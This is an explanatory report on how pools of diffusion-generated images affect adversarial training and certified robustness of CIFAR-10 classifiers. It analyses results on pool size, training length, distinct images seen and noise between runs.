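# Diminishing returns from more generated images in adversarial training on CIFAR-10

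## Adversarial training with generated CIFAR-10 images

Changes to a photograph that are too faint for a person to notice can often make an image classifier give the wrong label. The altered image is called an adversarial example, and the standard defence is adversarial training. At every training step, an algorithm alters the images so that the current network misclassifies them, and the network then learns from the altered versions. Much of the research on this defence uses CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, such as airplanes, frogs and trucks, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing.

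Researchers usually measure robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly after an attack. By default, the attacker may change each colour value of each pixel by at most 8/255, or eight steps on the 0-to-255 scale of an ordinary image file. Researchers call this limit the ℓ∞ threat model because it bounds the largest change to any single value.

Since 2021, much of the progress in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has come from training on generated images alongside the real ones. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) reached just over 70 percent with 50 million generated images. But each additional million improves accuracy less than the one before.

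### The training objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal of adversarial training as a problem with two layers:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y)\Big]$$

Here x is an image, y its label, f the network with weights θ, L a loss that grows as the prediction gets worse, δ the change that the attacker adds, and ε the limit on that change, 8/255. The inner maximisation looks for the change that most increases the loss. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights to keep the loss low even with that change.

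There is no practical way to solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so researchers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack starts from a random point inside the permitted box around x and repeats one step:

$$x_k = \mathrm{clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big(x_{k-1} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x_{k-1}} L(f_\theta(x_{k-1}),\,y))\big)$$

The gradient shows whether raising or lowering each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image would increase the loss. Each step moves every value by α in that direction, and clipping then brings any value more than ε from the original back to that limit. Wang and colleagues train with ten steps of size 2/255, so a value that starts at its original level and keeps moving the same way reaches the limit after four steps.

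To test how good this approximation is, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around single test images. The final losses clustered tightly, which they took as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better. Their CIFAR-10 network kept 46 percent accuracy against PGD. In *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) report that training with ten PGD steps takes roughly ten times as long as ordinary training, which is why few results in the field come with error bars.

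The experiments with generated images mostly use a variant of the objective, TRADES, which Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They split robust error into natural error, where the network gets the unaltered image wrong, and boundary error, where it gets the unaltered image right but a wrong answer lies within the attacker's reach. The loss has a term for each. In the form that Wang and colleagues use, it is

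$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathrm{CE}(f_\theta(x),\,y) + \beta\,\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x')\big)\Big]$$

Cross-entropy (CE) penalises a wrong answer on the clean image. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far the predicted class probabilities move when the attacker replaces x with x′, and does not use the label. The weight β controls how much clean accuracy to give up for stability. Wang and colleagues set it to 5 on CIFAR-10.

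### What AutoAttack measures

A network can resist one attack and fail against another, so robust accuracy means little unless the attack is specified. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, combined four attacks with fixed settings into a standard test called AutoAttack. Two are versions of PGD that adapt their own step size and maximize different losses. FAB searches for the smallest change to the image that changes the prediction, and Square Attack uses the network's outputs but not its gradients. An image counts as correct if the network classifies it correctly under all four attacks.

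AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks, is stricter than any of them alone. For one large network from *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021), robust accuracy was 65.95 percent after the first attack and 63.62 percent after the second, and the other two did not lower it further. A PGD attack of 40 steps (PGD-40) takes less compute and gives a robust accuracy about one percentage point higher than AutoAttack does. Researchers use it mainly to pick the best checkpoint during training.

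AutoAttack accuracy is an upper bound on robustness as defined by the formula above, because the attacks can miss a harmful change that exists. Wang and colleagues consider it reliable for deterministic defences such as adversarial training, and the field has settled on it. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) reports more than 120 defence models on RobustBench, the public leaderboard for AutoAttack accuracy. The two 2021 papers test their networks against a slightly different mixture of attacks, which includes one called MultiTargeted. Using this mixture changes the 63.62 percent above to 63.58 percent.

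### Why robust classifiers need more data

A robust classifier has to be right across a whole box around every image, rather than only at the image itself. This can make the border between classes far more complicated, so learning it takes more examples. Schmidt and colleagues showed this theoretically in 2018. Gowal and colleagues summarise the result as a data requirement that grows polynomially with the number of input dimensions, which is 3,072 for CIFAR-10.

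The shortage of training images leads to robust overfitting, described by Rice and colleagues in 2020, in which robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images while it falls on the test images. For example, Wang and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 on the 50,000 real images alone for 400 passes. Its AutoAttack accuracy was 54.37 percent at the best checkpoint, after 91 passes, and 45.29 percent at the end. Early stopping, which means keeping the best checkpoint, avoids the nine-point loss, but most of the training then adds nothing to the final model.

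WRN-28-10 is a WideResNet, a common type of image network, with 28 layers and a width multiplier of 10. It has 36 million parameters. WRN-70-16, the other network that recurs in this literature, has 267 million.

The overfitting disappeared when Rebuffi and colleagues added 500,000 real photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images. Additional real photographs also raise the final score. In 2020, the best WRN-70-16 reached 65.87 percent with them and 57.14 percent without them. But few datasets have such a large source of extra photographs, and the maintainers of 80 Million Tiny Images have withdrawn the collection because it contains offensive images. The alternative is to generate the extra images.

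### From 50,000 real images to a million generated ones

The procedure that Gowal and colleagues set out in 2021 is still the template. A generative model first trains on only the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, because a generator that had learned from other photographs would bring in external data and make comparison with the 57.14 percent baseline unfair. The best generator Gowal and colleagues used was DDPM, a diffusion model from 2020. Diffusion models learn to remove noise from images, and they make new images by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. Wang and colleagues switched to EDM, a diffusion model from 2022 that needs only about 20 steps per image.

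Researchers usually evaluate image generators with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images in the feature space of a pretrained Inception network. A lower FID means that the two distributions are closer. On CIFAR-10, DDPM scores 3.28 and EDM scores 1.82, and robustness tends to rise as FID falls. However, as Gowal and colleagues point out, a model that memorised its training images would score almost perfectly even though its images would add nothing new.

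The generator then produces a fixed pool of images before the classifier starts training, and each image needs a label. The 2021 DDPM did not take a class as input, so an ordinary, non-robust classifier with 95.68 percent test accuracy labelled its images. The EDM used by Wang and colleagues does take a class as input, so the requested class serves as the label. The procedure tolerates a fair amount of labelling error. When Gowal and colleagues used a labelling classifier with only 74.47 percent accuracy, their WRN-70-16 still reached 59.83 percent robust accuracy, above the 2020 record.

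For their pool of 1 million images, Wang and colleagues generated 5 million and kept the 20% of each class on which an ordinary classifier was most confident. They kept every generated image for larger pools. Their 1-million and 5-million pools therefore differ in selection as well as size, so any difference in results between them may not be due to size alone.

Every training batch contains a fixed share of real images, and the rest come from the generated pool. The papers call the real share the original-to-generated ratio, which is misleading because a ratio of 0.3 means that 30 percent of the batch is real and 70 percent is generated. The attack and the TRADES loss are the same for real and generated images. The checkpoint is chosen using 1,024 held-out training images, and the final score comes from running AutoAttack on the 10,000 real test images.

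The generator learned from the same 50,000 images that the classifier already has, so it is not obvious why its images should help. To look for an explanation, Gowal and colleagues took 10,000 DDPM images and found each one's nearest neighbour among training images, test images and other generated images. About 29 percent were closest to a training image and about 29 percent to a test image. With mixup, a conventional augmentation that blends pairs of training images, the shares were 90 percent and 4 percent. So the diffusion model seems to fill in the space between the training images, producing images about as close to unseen real photographs as to the ones it learned from. They admit that the distance measure is crude, but it did predict which generators would help most.

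### The first gains

Rebuffi and colleagues reported the first results with 1 million DDPM images in March 2021. They also trained some of their networks with CutMix, an augmentation that pastes a patch of one image into another.

| Network | Addition to the 50,000 real images | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | none | 84.32 | 54.44 |
| WRN-28-10 | 1 million DDPM images | 85.97 | 60.73 |
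| WRN-28-10 | 1 million DDPM images, CutMix | 87.33 | 60.73 |
| WRN-70-16 | none (2020 record) | 85.29 | 57.14 |
| WRN-70-16 | 1 million DDPM images | 86.94 | 63.58 |
| WRN-70-16 | 1 million DDPM images, CutMix | 88.54 | 64.20 |

The generated images alone improved the larger network by 6.44 points, about three quarters of the gap between the 2020 records with and without external photographs. Half a million real photographs still helped more than a million generated ones. However, a WRN-28-10 trained only on the million generated images beat the same network trained on the 50,000 real images.

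These gains are too large to be due to chance. Ten WRN-28-10 networks that Rebuffi and colleagues trained without extra data varied by 0.39 points around their mean, and five that Wang and colleagues trained with 1 million EDM images varied by 0.12. This variation matters more for larger pools, where the reported improvements shrink to a few tenths of a point and most come from a single run.

### What an epoch contains

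With real data only, an epoch is one pass over the 50,000 training images. These papers still count 50,000 images as an epoch when they add generated images, regardless of the pool's size, so an epoch is no longer a full pass over the data.

Take a batch of 500 images at a ratio of 0.3. It contains 150 real images and 350 generated ones. A hundred such batches make an epoch, with 15,000 real images and 35,000 draws from the pool, where a draw means feeding one generated image to the network, repeats included. The size of the pool appears nowhere in this sum. The pool may hold 1 million images or 50 million, and the epoch comes out the same. (For CIFAR-10 pools above 1 million Wang and colleagues usually lower the ratio to 0.2, which makes it 40,000 draws.)

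This convention makes comparisons fair because two runs with the same batch size and number of epochs take the same training time, even if one uses no generated images. It also means that a pool size doesn't fully describe an experiment without an epoch count, and early papers are inconsistent about epoch counts. Rebuffi et al. and Gowal et al. report identical scores for the DDPM networks, 60.73 and 63.58 percent, but Rebuffi et al. give 800 epochs and a filtered pool, while Gowal et al. give 400 epochs and an unfiltered one. Since the second paper grew out of the first, the scores are almost certainly from one set of measurements, and it is unclear which training length produced them.

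When 30% of each batch is original images, a 400-epoch run draws generated images 14 million times. Enlarging the pool of generated images from 1 million to 50 million doesn't change the number of draws, the network or the compute required. It reduces the average number of times the run uses each generated image from 14 to 0.28.

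## Growing the pool while training length stays fixed

Wang and colleagues provide the cleanest measurement of a larger pool's effect. They trained a WRN-28-10 ten times with the same settings, changing only the number of EDM images. Every run lasted 400 epochs with batches of 512, or about 39,000 weight updates. The nine runs with generated images used an original-to-generated ratio of 0.3, so each drew generated images 14 million times.

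| Generated images in the pool | Best epoch | AutoAttack accuracy, best epoch (%) | AutoAttack accuracy, last epoch (%) | Gain per doubling (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 91 | 54.37 | 45.29 | – |
| 50,000 | 171 | 55.71 | 48.85 | – |
| 100,000 | 274 | 58.85 | 53.42 | 3.14 |
| 200,000 | 365 | 59.91 | 59.11 | 1.06 |
| 500,000 | 395 | 62.76 | 62.77 | 2.16 |
| 1 million | 394 | 63.35 | 63.50 | 0.59 |
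| 5 million | 395 | 64.05 | 64.05 | 0.30 |
| 10 million | 396 | 64.19 | 64.28 | 0.14 |
| 20 million | 399 | 64.27 | 64.16 | 0.08 |
| 50 million | 395 | 64.53 | 64.51 | 0.20 |

The last column is calculated as the rise in best-epoch accuracy from the row above, divided by the number of doublings between the two pool sizes.

The first million generated images add 8.98 points to robust accuracy, and the next 49 million add 1.18. Clean accuracy flattens even sooner, rising from 84.55 to 91.13 percent with the first million images and then staying between 91.15 and 91.25 percent for every larger pool.

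Doublings are a more forgiving unit than millions. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, give an intuition for why accuracy might grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. Suppose that the answer on a test image depends only on the few training images most similar to it. The chance that the nth training image is one of those few is roughly proportional to 1/n, and these chances add up to a logarithm. Every doubling would then be worth about the same. In the series above the doublings themselves lose most of their value, so the returns diminish faster than a logarithm would have them. (The dip at 200,000 images is probably an accident of one checkpoint, since PGD-40 accuracy rises more evenly there.)

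### Which steps exceed the noise

The five runs with 1 million images scored 63.35 ± 0.12 percent, and the other rows appear to be single runs. If 0.12 is a standard deviation and also applies to the other pools, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.17 points. A step smaller than twice that, or 0.34 points, could easily be chance.

Every step up to 5 million images passes this test, but none of the later steps does. Going from 5 to 10 million adds 0.14 points, or 14 of the 10,000 test images, and the next two steps add 0.08 and 0.26. Together, the three steps add 0.48 points, which does pass. PGD-40 accuracy also rises at each step, from 64.88 percent at 5 million to 65.35 at 50 million. So there is probably a real gain beyond 5 million images, but it is too small to establish from any single step.

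This conclusion is only probable because the noise estimate is itself rough. With five runs, the 95 percent confidence interval for the standard deviation is about 0.07 to 0.34 points, assuming normally distributed scores. At the upper end, even the 0.48 points would be unremarkable. More recent measurements make the upper end look unlikely. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) adds an extra training signal to the same recipe and reports spreads of 0.03 to 0.20 points across five CIFAR-10 setups.

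Small changes to the recipe matter as much as these later increases in pool size. On the 5-million pool, lowering the ratio from 0.3 to 0.2 raises AutoAttack accuracy from 64.05 to 64.25 percent, a larger gain than doubling the pool gives. In a separate comparison of batch sizes, Wang and colleagues report 65.21 percent for a WRN-28-10 trained on 5 million images, apparently with the same batch size and number of epochs. They don't explain why this is 1.16 points above the 64.05 percent in the series, a difference about as large as the whole gain from 1 million to 50 million images. A longer run than the stated 400 epochs would account for it, but this is a guess. Comparisons within the series are therefore safer than comparisons with the paper's other experiments.

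### What counts as saturation

Wang and colleagues write that generated images beyond the first 500,000 bring no significant improvement. This is too strong for accuracy, which rises by another 1.77 points between 500,000 and 50 million images, about ten times the standard deviation of a difference between two runs. The claim is much closer to true for robust overfitting, which they were mainly discussing there.

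The disagreement is partly about what "saturated" means. For a given network and training length, a pool is saturated if doubling it again would raise AutoAttack accuracy by less than a chosen threshold. For this WRN-28-10, the pool saturates at 500,000 images with a threshold of 1 point, at 1 million with half a point, and at 5 million with a quarter of a point. A threshold of a tenth of a point gives no usable answer, because the gain per doubling falls to 0.08 points and then recovers to 0.20, and single runs cannot reliably detect differences that small.

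Shares of the total gain show a similar spread. A pool of 500,000 images gives 83 percent of the improvement from a pool of 50 million, a pool of 1 million gives 88 percent, and a pool of 5 million gives 95 percent. It may therefore be correct to place saturation at either 500,000 or 5 million images.

### The end of robust overfitting

The two accuracy columns start 9.08 points apart. The gap shrinks to 6.86 points with 50,000 generated images, 5.43 with 100,000 and 0.80 with 200,000. From 500,000 on, the scores never differ by more than 0.15 points, and neither is consistently higher.

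The first 500,000 generated images improve the last-epoch result by 17.48 points. A little over half of that gain comes from preventing overfitting, and the remaining 8.39 points are what the images add when training already uses early stopping.

Part of even those 8.39 points comes from the end of overfitting. With 500,000 generated images, the best checkpoint comes at epoch 395 instead of 91, so the network keeps improving for over four times as many epochs in a run of the same length. More images can add little to this effect because the best epoch cannot move much closer to 400. Robust overfitting does not explain the gains from 500,000 to 50 million images, which are 1.77 points in best-epoch accuracy and 1.74 in last-epoch accuracy.

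### The filter at 1 million images

Wang and colleagues filtered only the 1-million pool by classifier confidence. The increase from 1 million to 5 million images, the last to produce a gain clearly larger than the noise, therefore also adds images that the classifier classified with less confidence.

The filter could bias the result in either direction. High-confidence images are more likely to match their labels, which should help the 1-million network. If so, a network trained on an unfiltered million would have scored below 63.35 percent, and the true effect of size is larger than the measured 0.70 points. But high-confidence images are also easy, and a network may learn more about the boundaries between classes from hard ones. In that case filtering lowered the 1-million network's score, and part of the 0.70 points comes from removing the filter.

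The size of the step also depends on the measure. It is 0.70 points in AutoAttack accuracy at the best epoch and 0.55 at the last, but only 0.21 points in the best PGD-40 accuracy.

Other researchers filter far less aggressively. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023) describes a generated CIFAR-10 set that leaves out only the lowest-scoring 20 percent of images. The classifier that scored them was also trained on 940 million outside photographs, so the set is not strictly free of external data. Settling the matter for adversarial training would require training a WRN-28-10 on one million unfiltered generated images with everything else unchanged.

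### Unfiltered pools and certified networks

In *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models*, Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2023) studied a different kind of defence, using 1 million images from the 5-million pool of Wang and colleagues. To avoid the bias described above, they did not select the images by confidence. They compared this subset with the full 5 million and with 10 million.

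Their networks use an architecture that limits how far the output can move when the input changes by a given amount, rather than adversarial training. If the top class's score leads the runner-up's by more than an input change of a given size could close, no attack of that size can alter the prediction. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly with this guarantee. It is a lower bound on true robustness, whereas AutoAttack accuracy is an upper bound.

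Altstidl and colleagues tested two architectures against the usual ℓ∞ threat model and two against an ℓ2 threat model, which limits the Euclidean length of the whole change to 36/255. They varied the number of epochs, the size of the ℓ2 networks and whether one architecture, SortNet, used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. They trained each of the resulting 27 configurations with no generated images and with each of the three pools. In the runs that used a pool, 30 percent of the images in each batch were real. The table gives the longest runs, with the largest size of each ℓ2 network and the version of SortNet without dropout.

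| Network | Threat model | Draws (millions) | Certified accuracy, no generated images (%) | 1 million | 5 million | 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞-dist Net | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 56 | 34.00 | 37.53 | 37.20 | 37.03 |
| SortNet | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 210 | 36.50 | 41.76 | 41.52 | 41.78 |
| LOT | ℓ2, 36/255 | 21 | 64.39 | 68.93 | 69.05 | 69.03 |
| GloroNet | ℓ2, 36/255 | 84 | 65.21 | 68.05 | 68.12 | 68.11 |

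Averaged over all 27 configurations, the first million generated images add 2.9 points of certified accuracy, and going from 1 million to 10 million adds 0.03 points. Both averages were calculated from the published results for this report. Altstidl and colleagues warn that a new random seed or a small change to the setup can shift certified accuracy by 0.5 to 1 point, which is more than most of the differences between the three pools.

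In one apparent exception, all nine configurations of LOT do better with 5 million images than with 1 million, by 0.2 points on average. But when Altstidl and colleagues trained the same nine with a different learning-rate schedule, only five did better with the larger pool.

The draws column shows that each of these runs draws at least 21 million generated images, more than twice the largest pool, so the flat results can't be explained by the networks not seeing the extra images. Robust overfitting doesn't explain the gain from the first million images either, because the best and last epochs of these networks never differ by more than half a point, even without generated images.

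Altstidl and colleagues point instead to the generalisation gap, the difference between accuracy on the training images and accuracy on the test images. The larger this gap is without generated images, the more the network gains from them. For example, SortNet with dropout has a gap of 4.16 points, and generated images add at most 1.60 points of certified accuracy. Without dropout, the gap is 12.89 points and the gain reaches 4.27 (both after 3,000 epochs). One million images close most of the gap, and Altstidl and colleagues expect the amount of generated data not to matter once it is closed.

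It is uncertain how much of this carries over to adversarial training, because these networks are different, use a different training method, and start from much lower accuracy against the same ℓ∞ threat. Still, growing an unfiltered pool from 1 to 5 million images gives them no average gain, which makes it more plausible that the filter accounts for part of the 0.70 points in the adversarial series.

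### Later measurements

Prach and Lampert trained certified networks on sets both smaller and larger than the 50,000 real images. They first used subsets of the real images, doubling the number of epochs whenever they halved the set so that compute stayed the same. Each doubling of the data raised certified accuracy against the ℓ2 threat by about 5 points. They then added up to 1 million of Wang and colleagues' generated images and trained every network for 3,000 epochs. The larger sets therefore also got more compute, which should have helped, but the gains still diminished when the network stayed the same size.

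The gains from adding generated images faded for some methods, but the estimated accuracy of randomized smoothing kept rising with the amount of data. Randomized smoothing certifies a prediction by taking a vote over many noisy copies of the image.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of certified networks, describes their accuracy as "improving monotonically in the number of generated samples". The results of Altstidl and colleagues do not support this above 1 million images. The review also cites the rate of 5 points per doubling, but that rate comes from subsets of the real training set, so it is weak evidence of how much a fiftieth million generated images would add.

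The certified accuracies in the table are now well out of date. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) report 81.7 percent against the ℓ2 threat, compared with 69.05 percent for Altstidl and colleagues. A larger pool does not seem to be the reason, since Hu and colleagues reuse the generated set from *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, and Prach and Lampert report that this set has 1 million images.

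For adversarial training, nobody appears to have repeated the ten-pool series with several runs per pool. Huang and colleagues come closest, training on Wang and colleagues' pools of 1, 20 and 50 million images. But they change the number of epochs or the network along with the pool, so their results do not isolate the effect of pool size.

Their extra training signal pushes the classifier's internal features towards those of the diffusion model that made the images. With 1 million images and 400 epochs, a WRN-28-10 reaches 64.09 percent with this signal and 63.35 percent without it. In Wang and colleagues' series, a similar improvement required a pool of 5 million images.

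### Too little capacity?

Wang and colleagues think the gains flatten because a WRN-28-10 is too small to take advantage of all the generated images, so they used the larger WRN-70-16 for their record. The explanation is plausible, but the series cannot test it because every row uses the same network. The WRN-28-10 passes 67 percent when it trains for longer on the 20-million pool, so 64 percent is not its limit. A 400-epoch run also draws only 14 million generated images, fewer than either of the two largest pools contains.

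## How training length limits the images a model sees

A 400-epoch run makes only 14 million draws, so the network never trains on most of a pool of 50 million images. The flat accuracies beyond 5 million images could therefore mean that more images help little, or that training ended before the network had trained on them.

Three counts are needed to tell these explanations apart: the pool size, the number of draws, and the number of distinct images seen, which is how many different generated images the network trains on at least once. Papers usually report the pool size and the number of epochs, and readers have to work out the other two counts themselves.

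Loose wording can hide the difference between the number of unique images and the number of samples processed in training. *Lipschitz Thinking* describes the leading CIFAR-10 network as trained on 300 million unique images, whereas Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, count 500 million samples for the same network. Both figures are right, because the run went through three sets of 100 million images between one and a half and two times each. Huang and colleagues call pools of 1, 20 and 50 million images "different training budget setups", but a larger pool doesn't increase training compute unless the run also gets longer.

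### From draws to distinct images

According to Bartoldson and colleagues, Wang and colleagues sampled with replacement. Each draw picks at random from the whole pool, regardless of which images have already come up. If the pool holds N images, one draw misses a given image with probability 1 − 1/N, and T draws in a row all miss it with probability (1 − 1/N)^T. For a large pool this is very close to e^(−T/N). Adding up every image's chance of being seen gives the expected number of distinct images:

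$$D = N\left[1-\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)^{T}\right] \approx N\left(1-e^{-T/N}\right)$$

When there are far fewer draws than images in the pool, almost every draw brings a new image and D is close to T. When there are far more draws than images, the network sees nearly every image and D is close to N. With 14 million draws, chance has little effect on D, whose standard deviation is below 1,300 images for every pool in the table.

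| Generated images in the pool | Average draws per image | Distinct images seen (millions) | Share of the pool never seen (%) | AutoAttack accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 14 | 1.0 | 0 | 63.35 |
| 5 million | 2.8 | 4.7 | 6 | 64.05 |
| 10 million | 1.4 | 7.5 | 25 | 64.19 |
| 20 million | 0.7 | 10.1 | 50 | 64.27 |
| 50 million | 0.28 | 12.2 | 76 | 64.53 |

The accuracies are the best-epoch results of the fixed-length series. The three middle columns are arithmetic, not a published finding.

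A pool of 50 million images is ten times as large as one of 5 million, but it gives the network only 2.6 times as many distinct images. Doubling the pool to 100 million would raise the count from 12.2 to 13.1 million, and the training length limits it to 14 million however large the pool is. Part of the flattening therefore comes from the training length used in the test.

Limited training length may explain a large part of the slowdown. As the pool grows from 5 to 50 million images, accuracy rises by 0.14 points per doubling of the pool, about half the rate between 1 and 5 million. Per doubling of the distinct images the model sees, the gain is 0.31 points as the pool grows from 1 to 5 million and 0.35 points from 5 to 50 million, so the slowdown disappears. These rates are rough because single runs are noisy and the 1-million pool was filtered, so there could still be a moderate decline.

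The formula can't explain the diminishing returns in pools of up to 1 million images. The gain per doubling already shrinks over that range, even though a 400-epoch run uses practically every image in the pool.

Sampling without replacement would give a run of 14 million draws 14 million distinct images, whether the pool held 20 million or 50 million. Bartoldson and colleagues generally sampled this way, but some of their training jobs hit a 12-hour limit and restarted with a new random order, which repeated some images. They compared such a run with one that avoided the problem and found no notable difference. This comparison covers only occasional repeats, so it provides little evidence about a run that uses every image 14 times.

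When images are drawn with replacement, it takes a long time to show a network most of a large pool. Reaching 95 percent of 50 million images takes 150 million draws, or about 3,750 epochs at a ratio of 0.2. Wang and colleagues report that a WRN-28-10 needs 3.45 minutes per epoch on four A100 GPUs with batches of 2,048, so 3,750 epochs would take about nine days. Drawing without replacement would show the network all 50 million images once in 1,250 epochs.

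### Longer runs on a pool of 20 million

Wang and colleagues measured the effect of training length directly by training a WRN-28-10 on a pool of 20 million images for six different numbers of epochs, with batches of 2,048. The numbers of draws and distinct images in the table are again calculated, and assume the ratio of 0.2 that they normally use for pools above 1 million.

| Epochs | Weight updates | Draws (millions) | Distinct images seen (millions) | AutoAttack accuracy (%) |
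|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 9,800 | 16 | 11.0 | 63.69 |
| 800 | 19,500 | 32 | 16.0 | 65.66 |
| 1,200 | 29,300 | 48 | 18.2 | 66.31 |
| 1,600 | 39,100 | 64 | 19.2 | 67.14 |
| 2,000 | 48,800 | 80 | 19.6 | 67.22 |
| 2,400 | 58,600 | 96 | 19.8 | 67.31 |

(The true number of draws may be slightly higher. Batches of 2,048 don't divide 50,000 evenly, and if the last batch is a full one, an epoch processes 51,200 images. That adds 2.4 percent.)

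Increasing training from 400 to 1,600 epochs adds 3.45 points, nearly three times what the fixed-length series gains from 1 million to 50 million images, and takes another 69 hours on the four GPUs. The next 800 epochs take 46 hours and add 0.17 points, which is no more than the noise between two runs. For this network and this pool, training beyond 1,600 epochs therefore brings little or no further gain.

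Wang and colleagues also varied the length of training on the 50,000 real images alone. Longer training made these networks worse, as expected from robust overfitting.

Repetition of the real images can't be the whole cause of that decline. A 400-epoch run on real data uses each real image 400 times. The 2,400-epoch run with the 20-million-image pool uses each real image about 480 times, because a fifth of every batch is real, yet it has the highest accuracy in the series. The difference is that the other four fifths of each batch come from the pool, and each pool image is used fewer than five times on average.

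### More draws or more distinct images?

In the epoch series, longer runs give the network both more training and more distinct images. Between 400 and 1,600 epochs, the number of distinct images rises from 11.0 to 19.2 million, which is less than a doubling. At the rates calculated above, that increase would account for about 0.3 of the 3.45 points. The rest must come from training longer on images the network has mostly already seen.

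A pool of 5 million images is a better check because even a short run uses nearly all of it. Wang and colleagues trained on this pool at three settings: 400 epochs with batches of 512, 800 epochs with batches of 1,024, and 1,600 epochs with batches of 2,048. All three involve about 39,000 weight updates, so the longer runs use more images per update. Their other experiments provide most of the table's entries for the other pools.

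| Generated images in the pool | Ratio | 400 epochs, batch 512 (%) | 800 epochs, batch 1,024 (%) | 1,600 epochs, batch 2,048 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.3 | 63.35 | 63.96 | – |
| 5 million | 0.3 | 64.05 | 65.40 | 66.29 |
| 5 million | 0.2 | 64.25 | 65.53 | 66.34 |
| 20 million | 0.3 at 400 epochs, 0.2 at 1,600 | 64.27 | – | 67.14 |
| 50 million | 0.3 at 400 epochs, 0.2 at 1,600 | 64.53 | – | 67.17 |

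With 5 million images and a ratio of 0.2, quadrupling the training length raises accuracy from 64.25 to 66.34 percent. The number of distinct images the model sees rises only from 4.8 to 5.0 million, so hardly any of this gain can come from new images. A repeated image still differs slightly as a training example each time, because the training code crops and flips it at random and the attack starts afresh against a network whose weights have changed.

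Repeated images become less useful, however. At a ratio of 0.3, moving from 400 to 800 epochs adds 1.35 points with 5 million images but only 0.61 points with 1 million. By the end of the longer run, each image has been used 28 times on average in the smaller pool and 5.6 times in the larger one. As a result, the advantage of 5 million images over 1 million grows from 0.70 points at 400 epochs to 1.44 points at 800, so the shorter runs understate the benefit of the larger pool.

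### Three pools at 1,600 epochs

Longer training also increases the gain from larger image sets. Going from 5 to 20 million images adds 0.22 points at 400 epochs, which could be chance, and 0.80 points at 1,600 epochs, which is well outside the noise. At a ratio of 0.2, the 1,600-epoch run draws 64 million generated images, so it uses each image an average of 12.8 times with a set of 5 million and 3.2 times with a set of 20 million.

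At 1,600 epochs, going from 20 to 50 million generated images adds only 0.03 points, or three of the 10,000 test images, even though the number of distinct images the network trains on rises from 19.2 to 36.1 million. A lack of training time therefore can't explain the flat result as it can at 400 epochs.

From 5 to 20 million distinct images, each doubling added about 0.4 points. At that rate, the step to 50 million would have added 0.38 points rather than 0.03. Three single runs can produce a shortfall of this size by chance, though not often (it is roughly one and a half standard deviations). The slowdown is likely, but only repeated runs could establish it.

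The number of times each image is repeated fits these results fairly well. A larger pool helps most when the smaller one would repeat its images many times (14 times for the 0.70-point gain, 28 for the 1.44-point gain and 12.8 for the 0.80-point gain). Where the smaller pool repeats its images only about three times, as with 5 million images at 400 epochs or 20 million at 1,600, the next increase adds little. This is an inference from a handful of single runs on one architecture, and one of the pools is filtered. It suggests that no fixed pool size marks the point of saturation, because a pool that is large enough for a short run can be too small for a long one.

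Wang and colleagues needed about 11 hours on four A100 GPUs to generate 5 million images. At that speed, expanding the pool from 5 to 20 million images takes another 33 hours and raises accuracy by 0.80 points at 1,600 epochs. Adding 30 million more takes 66 hours and raises it by 0.03 points.

### Records that change both at once

Headline results rarely vary pool size and training length separately. The best-known pair for the WRN-28-10 is 63.35 percent with 1 million images and 67.17 percent with 50 million, but the second run is also four times as long and uses larger batches. Enlarging the pool at 400 epochs gives 1.18 points of the 3.82-point gain, and the other 2.64 appear only in the longer run. Wang and colleagues compare the same two settings for the ℓ2 threat model, where accuracy rises from 79.98 to 83.63 percent, and for CIFAR-100, a version of the dataset with 100 classes.

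The earlier DDPM records have the same problem. In the table that Wang and colleagues compiled, Rebuffi and colleagues reach 60.73 percent with 1 million generated images and 800 epochs, and Gowal and colleagues reach 63.38 percent with 100 million generated images and 2,000 epochs, both on a WRN-28-10. Some of the 2.65-point improvement surely comes from training for two and a half times as many epochs, not from having a pool a hundred times as large. Training for 2,000 epochs processes only 100 million images in total, including the real ones, so the network cannot have trained on the entire pool.

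Even the network that took Wang and colleagues past 70 percent did not train on all of its 50 million generated images. Its 2,000 epochs at a ratio of 0.2 amount to 80 million draws, which include about 40 million distinct images.

### Batch size, learning rate and chance

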